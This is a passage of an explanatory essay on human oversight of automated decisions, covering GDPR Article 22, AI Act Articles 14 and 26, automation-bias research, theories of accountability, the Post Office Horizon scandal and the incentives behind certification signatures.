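The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal replaced the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions were allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It also loosened the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

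That phrase would change how "necessary" is interpreted. The regulators wrote in WP251 that automation is not necessary for a contract if an organisation could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. A lender whose staff could easily assess each application would therefore struggle to justify leaving the decision to software. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of a human would no longer count against the lender, so it would have less reason to hire a reviewer, whether nominal or real.

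Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first removed this change and later restored part of it. The Council's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), deleted the new Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion because it preserved the existing right, and urged governments not to reopen the question.

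The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, reopened Article 22 with another amended version. It restored the person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and it kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. But the accompanying explanation still appears to include the Commission's main point, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. Where several automated methods would be equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive, so it compares automated methods with each other and no longer with a decision made by a person.

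The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists the main changes to the GDPR but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived. That wording had already changed direction once in three months, which makes the May draft weak evidence of what the governments agreed in October.

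The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. The industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the proposal, largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions in their joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The full Parliament may not follow them. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the campaign group noyb's view that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

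The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and can only then begin negotiating with the Council. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force. Even the Commission's version would do little for the welfare office, which has no contract with its claimants and would still need a law authorising its automated refusals. The office may also have to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person takes the final decision.

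## The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives claimants rights over the welfare office's decisions. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly treats the office's software as a product that must be safe before anyone sells or uses it. It therefore splits the duty of human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Here the provider would be a software company and the deployer would be the welfare office. If the office had built the software itself, it would be both.

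The duty covers only high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, credit scoring and public services. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Software that decides who qualifies for benefits would normally be among them, if it counts as AI. The duty will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027.

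A provider can exempt a listed system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on software meant only to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement beforehand. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, and the welfare office's software may well do that.

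### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It does not require anyone to approve individual decisions. The agency might still comply if the software sent refusals automatically while an official watched for faults and could halt the process. Those refusals would be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an agency could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be taking solely automated decisions, because the court in SCHUFA looked at how far the whole process depended on the score.

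Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot skip those requirements and leave the benefits officer to catch the resulting errors.

Under the third paragraph, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider might design the software to show the original payslip beside the figure taken from it, or state in the instructions how many refusals one person at the agency can review in a day. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and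 context of use".

The fourth paragraph lists five abilities. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
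- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The list does not mention time, although the benefits officer could hardly use most of these abilities without it.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 requires human sign-off only for *remote biometric identification*, identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under the fifth paragraph, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

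If each reviewer working alone would stop 60 per cent of false matches, two reviewers judging independently would together stop 84 per cent, because a false match gets through only when both miss it. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 60 per cent. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the paragraph does not forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer.

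There is some evidence that adding a colleague achieves little. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with automated aids. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. But the crew members worked together instead of verifying separately, so the study is better evidence about shared checking than about the arrangement in the Act.

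Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, has also criticised the rule, pointing out that the draft Act gave no reason for requiring two people only for biometrics. He argued that two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgements, and that a third should be added if accuracy was the aim. His objection is strongest if false matches and missed matches matter equally. Because both reviewers must confirm a match, the rule reduces false matches but causes more true ones to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10 per cent of true matches, two independent reviewers would together reject 19 per cent.

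EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those fields a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but review by one person might be enough to satisfy that rule.

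### Who owes what to whom

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources to provide that oversight.

| Who has the duty | Who benefits directly | What the duty involves |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | A system that people can oversee, with measures built in or set out for the deployer |
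| Deployer | The people it assigns to oversight | Training, authority and support |
| Deployer | Provider and regulators | Reporting risks and serious incidents, and suspending a system that may be dangerous |
| Deployer that is an employer | Workers subject to the system, and their representatives | Notice before using it at work |
| Deployer of an Annex III system | People affected by its decisions | Notice that it is using the system |

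"Support" could include enough time to read a file. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that the deployers control its causes. The agency might also need to have its officers decide some claims from scratch to maintain their skills, which the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues depend on practice.

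The Act's fines fall on these organisations. A breach of the oversight duty can bring a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools. Each EU country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so the welfare agency might pay much less or nothing. The officer owes nothing under either article, because she uses the software under the agency's authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can be a natural person, so a doctor in private practice who bought a diagnostic system might be both deployer and overseer and have to pay the fine herself.

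These rules don't protect the officer from other laws. Article 26 leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law in place, and neither article limits what an employer may do to an overseer who performs badly. Depending on the country and her contract, the agency might be able to discipline or dismiss her, and a claimant might be able to sue her for negligence. If the system causes harm, how far the overseer followed the instructions will matter, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. A record that the agency trained her about automation bias could help the agency avoid a fine and then count against her at a disciplinary hearing, in which case the oversight rules would have helped to put her in a moral crumple zone.

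She could also use the rules in her defence. If the agency punished her for sending files back, she could argue that it had never given her the authority Article 26 requires. If it punished her for missing errors at one file a minute, she could argue that it had denied her the necessary support. Courts have yet to consider such arguments, since the duties do not yet apply. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that workplaces tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. They were not overseers under the Act, but an overseer who let AI do her review could also lose her job.

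### Does knowing about automation bias reduce it?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a duty to display a notice.

An experiment for NASA suggests that a notice alone would achieve little. Skitka reports in *Automation* that 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. These students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one never did.

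They knew that the aid could be wrong, and they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed it when their instruments showed that it was wrong.

The aid also failed to report six events that the instruments showed. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Despite the errors it caused, the aid improved performance overall. The aided group responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group.

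Telling people that a machine is fallible is different from teaching them about their own tendency to follow it. In their study of crews, Skitka and colleagues also found that training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Similar training might therefore help the benefits officer with misread payslips, but probably not with missing warnings.

Research on political persuasion is more encouraging about warnings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled two experiments with 3,208 participants and found that short warnings reduced AI's effect on people's attitudes and beliefs by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Overseers have a harder task than people resisting persuasion, who can simply refuse to change their minds. An overseer who rejected every decision would also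 reject the correct ones.

People often reject good advice already. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as reluctant to follow correct advice, and in both groups that reluctance was more common than following incorrect advice. The cadets may have differed from the public before they enrolled, so the comparison does not show that training protected them. The results suggest that the Act leaves out much of the problem by naming only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the awareness duty might encourage providers to design systems that make overseers reject too much. In the welfare office, an overcautious officer who reviewed approvals as well as refusals could delay money to people entitled to it.

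*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the AI was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI, and in some conditions participants became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on it.

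### Changing the screen, the workload and the incentives

Laux and Ruschemeier list factors besides awareness that researchers link to automation bias, including tiredness, workload, screen design and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The deployer controls most of these, although the provider controls the screen design. Article 14 nonetheless gives the awareness duty only to the provider.

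The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants completed an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Letting the benefits officer return a file with one click, and asking for her reasons later, could encourage more corrections than another hour of training.

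Making checking easier should also help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports earlier findings that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Showing the payslip next to the extracted figure would meet that condition, but a paragraph about how the software weighs evidence probably would not. The same review cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they must decide before seeing its answer. The heart-sound experiment found no such benefit, so a provider should test this procedure before depending on it.

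*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found people relied more on automation when they were short of time, while others found they relied on it less. These mixed findings do not justify the officer's quota, because a minute is too short to review a medical report, however little she trusts the software.

Incentives may explain some of the measured bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to take care. But an employer cannot simply order people to care. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed in flight scenarios with automated systems. Pilots who *felt* accountable,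 however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

These studies used different tasks, so the remedies cannot be ranked from their results. But a better screen or a lower quota has an advantage over awareness of bias, because it can help an officer who is not thinking about it.

### Effective oversight without a measure

Some critics object that Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" still has legal force, because a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not met the duty. Gaube, Laux and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They concede that researchers do not yet understand what conditions make oversight effective.

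A regulator would struggle to prove a breach of the awareness duty, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to depend on experts who examine how the reviewers worked, including the times recorded for their decisions. The benefits officer's 420 signatures in seven hours would be useful evidence. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but if a case began after that, the logs might be gone unless another law required the agency to keep them longer.

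The right decision can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's measure, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably judge the process to have been fair. An overseer who accepted the result did not necessarily do so because of automation bias.

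Laux argues more broadly that overseers need oversight themselves. They may lack the competence to judge a system, or they may be tired, bored or under pressure to agree. Democracies deal with the same weaknesses in officials through elections, juries and the separation of powers, and in his view this built-in distrust makes it reasonable to trust them. He proposes applying the same distrust to human overseers through justification, fixed terms, collective decisions, limited powers, rights of appeal and transparency. The justification principle would require a public body to justify how it oversees its software, ideally with tests of whether its reviewers can do the job.

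Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it covers everything from exam marking to border control, so no single catch rate or minimum review time would suit every case. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that prescribing the same measures everywhere would miss important context. The duty can also become stricter, because oversight must be commensurate with the risks. An agency whose decisions might leave someone without money for food should find it harder to defend a one-minute review than an organisation whose decisions matter less.

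Proportionality is a good answer to the demand for a uniform rule, but it determines how much oversight a system needs, not whether the oversight works. The Parliament Magazine argued while the Act was still a draft that the law should require tests of human oversight. Without tests, a compliance team can point to paperwork. IAPP reports that teams often produce an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly. Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them would give a regulator better evidence, and the welfare office could easily afford it.

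### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The oversight duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted the agreed version on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. They also apply to deployers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms.

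The amendments delayed Article 14 without changing its wording. They also weakened a separate duty on *AI literacy*, the general knowledge that staff need to work with AI. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Deployers must still choose trained and competent overseers, so the benefits agency could not use the weaker rule to excuse an untrained officer.

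One reason the lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards and guidance were late. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify measures and procedures for human oversight. The law presumes that a provider who follows such *harmonised standards* meets the requirements they cover. The standards had not appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025, and the compromise text of May 2026 still described standards and guidance as delayed. McClune complained in November 2026 that nobody had explained exactly how companies should comply with the oversight duty or how anyone would enforce it.

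Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. A standard could also contain a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best approach, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system.

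## Answering for a decision and taking the blame for it

The AI Act's fines fall mostly on organisations, but a claimant who has wrongly lost her benefits will want an explanation from a person. The officer's signature seems to identify that person. Even if the officer never catches an error, the agency can claim that someone is accountable for every refusal, though whether that is true depends on what accountability requires.

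Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a manager or a journalist, and the consequences can range from prison to bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

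Suppose a claimant appeals and a tribunal calls the officer as a witness. When the judge asks about the decision, the officer doesn't know why the software counted a one-off gift as income, and she has never seen the bank statement. The tribunal can still criticise her by name, and the agency can still discipline her. She has a duty to explain but no explanation for the judge to question, so any judgement of her rests on little more than her signature. Of the elements in Bovens's definition, only the consequences work as intended. Bovens writes of an *obligation* to explain, which a person can have without being able to meet it, but answerability also requires the ability to explain.

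In the philosopher David Shoemaker's terms, a person is *answerable* for an action if it makes sense to ask why she judged it the right thing to do, and *accountable* for it if it is fitting to resent or punish her. His "answerable" covers only reasons, not the forum and its powers. The officer has no reasons for refusing a particular claim, because she made no judgement about it. But she has reasons for signing, such as the quota, the software's usual accuracy and the trouble of sending files back. She can therefore answer for the signature but not for the refusal, which is what the claimant wants explained.

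### Four barriers and one signature

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that arise when organisations hand important tasks to computers. She and several colleagues later revisited them for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). *Many hands* is the difficulty of attributing responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. In the welfare office, these people include the programmers, the managers who bought the software and the clerks who enter the claims. Developers may dismiss *bugs* as unavoidable. People may use the *computer as scapegoat*, telling a claimant that the system refused her. The technology industry may enjoy *ownership without liability*, keeping its rights over a product while denying responsibility for the harm the product does.

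Sign-off seems to solve the problem of many hands because it picks out one person in advance. Bovens describes other ways a forum can handle this problem. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or call the most senior official, who answers to outsiders for everyone and can then question subordinates. It can treat every member as responsible for the whole, which he thinks appropriate only in special cases such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the fairest way to decide punishment.

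Blaming the officer for every refusal she signs fits none of these. It means judging her by her formal position, as if she ran the agency, although she works near the bottom of it.

### Does the signer deserve the blame?

The case against blaming a nominal signer runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, enough to prevent it.
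2. Someone who signs decisions without the time or information to review them has neither the control nor the knowledge.
3. She therefore does not deserve blame for the wrong decisions she signs.
4. A forum that blames her anyway learns nothing about why they were wrong.

Many philosophers accept the requirement of control and knowledge, and Faas and colleagues adopt it when they say that an overseer must have helped cause a harm and understood the situation. But the law often makes people pay without proof of either. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer that was not careless may still have to compensate someone injured by its defective product. Employers likewise pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work.

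These rules determine who bears a cost, not who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse the two. Lawyers usually defend strict liability by arguing that the organisation profits from the risk, can insure against it and is well placed to reduce it. These are good reasons to make the agency or the software company pay, but they apply poorly to the officer, who earns a salary and can't change the software.

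Ministerial responsibility is harder to dismiss, because it can end a career. British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, including decisions they never saw. In the textbook example, Sir Thomas Dugdale resigned as agriculture minister in 1954 after an inquiry criticised his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset, though historians dispute how innocent he was. Bovens accepts that punishing ministers this way raises moral objections, because the penalty may bear little relation to what they did.

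So the convention shows that a country can have good reasons to impose consequences on someone who doesn't deserve them, but not that ministers deserve blame for things they knew nothing about. A minister can send for the file, question the officials and change how the department works, and the risk of losing office gives her a motive to do so. The benefits officer may lose her job in the same way, but she has none of those powers.

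A ship's captain can deserve blame even when he, like the officer, seems to lack control and knowledge. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain was in his cabin. Seven sailors died, and the Navy relieved him of command. A captain trains the officers who stand watch, decides who is fit to do so and gives orders about when to wake him. If he did these things badly, he deserves blame for decisions he took while awake. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier point when the person had control. Tracing the officer's refusals back leads mostly to other people, such as the manager who set her quota and the engineers who built the software.

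It also leads to the officer herself, because she chose to sign knowing that she hadn't read the files. She could have refused, reported the quota or looked for another job. The claim that she had neither control nor knowledge is therefore too strong. Although she had no control over whether the software misread a payslip, she decided whether to put her name on the letter, and she knew it implied a review that had not taken place.

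How much this counts against her depends on what she stood to lose by refusing and what refusing would have achieved. If a colleague would have signed the same file a minute later, her refusal would have protected nobody. Faas and colleagues use the term *pseudo-choice* for options that give an overseer no real chance of preventing harm, and they say oversight built on such options is not morally responsible. The officer had slightly more choice than that, so she deserves some blame for vouching for a review she did not carry out, and more if she never told anyone, but little for the misread payslip.

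A tribunal that asks why an officer signed could quickly discover that her agency allows one minute per file, so the claim that the forum learns nothing is too strong. The tribunal learns nothing only if it stops after identifying her. Bovens lists learning as one of three main purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control and preventing the abuse of power. If the agency dismisses the officer but keeps the one-minute limit, it has imposed a consequence without learning anything. This leaves open whether the threat of a penalty would make signers check more carefully.

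### Responsibility gaps and accountability sinks

Some philosophers think nobody deserves the blame for what certain machines do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap*. He argued that if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator may be able to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon chose to bomb soldiers who were surrendering, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and punishing the machine would make no sense. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

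Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate gaps. Signing off on a decision without scrutinizing it affects each gap differently.

| Gap | What is missing | What the signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | It provides someone to blame, deserving or not |
| Moral accountability | Anyone involved who understands what happened and can explain it to others | Nothing, because the signer cannot explain it |
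| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to citizens or a public forum | It provides an official to call, but not an explanation |
| Active responsibility | People with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | It may make things worse if the engineers rely on the signer and she relies on them |

The signature does not supply what is missing in any of the four, but it can make the gap harder to see. A claimant who receives an unsigned refusal might ask who decided, but if the letter carries a name, she may assume she knows. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar problem in emergency services that use drone swarms, where legal duties of oversight turn into prompts for an operator to confirm. The operator may remain formally responsible but lose the practical ability to interrupt or disagree.

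Sceptics reply that genuine gaps in responsibility are rare, because somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. This argument is convincing in the case of the welfare office. An engineer could trace a misread payslip to a fault in the software, and a manager could have tested the software on old claims before buying it. The officer's signature hides these people, who could have answered for the error. That is worse than hiding a gap, because a forum that looked past her would find them.

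Dan Davies describes a different way of protecting such people in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In an *accountability sink*, the person affected by a decision cannot reach anyone able to answer for it or change it. An airline passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can complain to the gate staff, but they are following a policy they did not write, and the managers who wrote it never meet the passenger. The clerk who insists on a paper insurance card works in a similar arrangement. Davies is mainly concerned that the complaint never reaches anyone who could act on it.

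An accountability sink leaves nobody to take the blame, while a moral crumple zone puts too much of it on the wrong person. One signature can produce both at different times. While refusals attract little attention, the officer who signs them can tell each claimant that the software decided. If a newspaper reports that a claimant starved, the agency can point out that the officer had signed the refusal.

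### The subpostmasters and Horizon

In September 1999 the state-owned British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu developed and supplied it. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches under contract, often inside a village shop.

Subpostmasters had to approve Horizon's statement of their branch's accounts before the branch could move into the next trading period. From 2005, they counted the cash and stock every four or five weeks, and Horizon compared the count with its own records. If the statement showed a shortfall, they could pay the money or accept it as a debt to settle later. The screen had no option to dispute the figure, so anyone who disagreed had to telephone a helpline. Subpostmasters could print some reports of their own transactions, but they could not inspect the software or the fuller records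 that Fujitsu held.

Some of the shortfalls did not exist. The statutory Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched that it could show false losses and gains. Williams was satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained what he calls the "fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. A new version in 2010 had similar faults, and he found that employees of both organisations knew about them. He has left the detailed evidence on who knew what for a later volume.

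Subpostmasters were not rubber stamps, and they began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. Many had counted the cash, seen that Horizon's figure made no sense and told the Post Office, but they could not refuse the figure or prove it wrong. A catch rate would misrepresent them, because they noticed errors that they could not stop.

The Post Office held subpostmasters liable under their contracts for the shortfalls, and between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted some of them, along with other branch workers, in England and Wales. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of subpostmasters, many of whom then lost their contracts. Some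 of those convicted went to prison, and some went bankrupt.

Families told the Post Office or the media that 13 people had taken their own lives because of Horizon. Williams could not make a definite finding about the cause of all these deaths, but considers a connection to Horizon a real possibility. By the end of September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1.731 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (2026).

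The subpostmasters had duties to explain and faced severe consequences, both elements of Bovens's definition, but they had almost no information with which to explain the apparent shortfalls. When an investigator asked where the money had gone, an innocent person could say only that they didn't know, which sounded evasive. For most of this period, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

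The signature could then become evidence of a crime. Some subpostmasters had declared cash they did not have so that the accounts would balance and the branch could keep trading. Prosecutors often charged them with both theft and false accounting. Williams has no doubt that most skilled barristers would have told their clients that they would probably go straight to prison if convicted of theft, but get a suspended or community sentence if they pleaded guilty to false accounting. Many people therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty to false accounting even if they had stolen nothing.

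These cases severely test the reply that the signer chose to sign, because people who declared cash that was not there knew that the declaration was false. A court could reasonably treat that as wrong in itself. But the signers had to choose between paying money they might not owe, accepting a debt they could not check and putting the branch at risk. The losses they concealed had often never happened. Any blame they deserved for the declaration was far too small to justify treating them as thieves. Courts later quashed many of the convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of those that remained in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

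Horizon's software did not learn, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. People had written the faulty code, people had received reports of its faults, and people had decided to keep relying on it. Post Office (2025) quotes the organisation's chair, Nigel Railton, as saying that "lots of people made choices over two decades", which fairly describes the problem of many hands. Horizon also reversed Nissenbaum's barrier of using the computer as a scapegoat for human mistakes, because the Post Office blamed people for mistakes the computer had made.

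Thirteen years of prosecutions did little to expose the faults, because most of them dealt with what the subpostmaster had done, with Horizon's figures taken as given. Convictions even seemed to confirm the figures. This changed when about 555 claimants sued the Post Office and made it defend the system. In two judgments in 2019, Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments and found, among other things, that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

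The inquiry could go further. It had the power to compel witnesses and documents, and its final phase heard from senior Post Office figures and current and former ministers, according to a timeline by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report* records that the inquiry sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents. By law, the inquiry cannot determine criminal or civil liability.

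The police are investigating possible crimes by those behind the Post Office Horizon scandal. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they are focusing on 15 suspects, have interviewed 12 of them under caution, and are still preparing files so that prosecutors can decide whether to bring charges. The police had said earlier that the files might be ready in late 2027 or early 2028. Within about a year of installing Horizon, the Post Office began prosecuting people who had signed its accounts, but a decision on whether to charge anyone who built, bought or vouched for the system may come more than 25 years after it was installed.

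### When a signature creates answerability

A signer can answer for a decision only if she has access to the reasons for it. A subpostmaster disputing a shortfall would have needed the full transaction records and a list of Horizon's known faults. The benefits officer needs the payslip, the medical report and the rule the software applied. She does not have to understand the code, but she must be able to say which facts led to the refusal and why they justify it. If nobody can extract such reasons from the software, the agency should not ask her to answer for the result. It should name the senior manager who decided to rely on the software, and that manager should answer for that decision.

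She also needs the power to refuse to sign, and using it has to change the outcome. A button marked "dispute" would have helped subpostmasters only if pressing it had frozen the debt until someone independent had investigated. Sending back a file should stop the decision from taking effect and should not count against the officer's quota. Otherwise she may be able to explain why a decision is wrong and still have to sign it.

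If the officer has reasons and the power to refuse, she can answer for her own part in the decision. But a forum that questions only her can still blame her for what others did. It must also be able to question the people who built and bought the software, and to see their test results and fault records. It should have no stake in the outcome, unlike the Post Office, which investigated and prosecuted people over money it claimed they owed it.

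An inquiry as large as Horizon's would be excessive for an ordinary refusal of benefits. A tribunal that can order the agency to disclose documents may be enough for a single case, and an ombudsman can look for patterns across many. If 30 claimants complained about misread payslips, an ombudsman would have good reason to question the software company, whereas separate disciplinary hearings might conclude only that each officer had been careless.

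## Signatures meant to force scrutiny: accounts, engineering and court papers

Accountability after a failure comes too late for the people already harmed, so some laws try to make signers check before they sign. They usually do this through *certification*, a signed personal statement that a document or design meets a standard, with penalties if the statement is false. American law uses certification for company accounts, building plans and court papers, with very uneven results.

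### When checking pays

Consider a signer who thinks only of her own costs. She will check a document before signing it if

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the document contains a defect, d is how much a check lowers the chance that the defect gets past her, c is the cost of the check to her, and L is her expected penalty if a defect gets past her. L accounts for the chance that nobody notices the defect, so a $500,000 penalty that follows one missed defect in ten counts as $50,000.

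Suppose 1 per cent of documents are defective, a check lowers the chance of passing a defect by d = 0.8, and the penalty L is $50,000. A check then saves the signer $400 on average, so she will carry it out if it costs $200. Now suppose she sees only a summary written by the people whose work she is approving, and d falls to 0.02. The same check saves her $10, and L would have to exceed $1 million before it was worth $200. If d is zero, no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Anyone who still signs is paid to carry a risk, as an insurer is, and her signature gives nobody a reason to trust the document.

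Checking also stops being worth its cost when defects become rare. With d at 0.8 and L at $50,000, a $200 check is no longer worthwhile once fewer than one document in 200 is defective. Below that rate, even an attentive signer can decide to stop checking because it costs more than it is expected to save.

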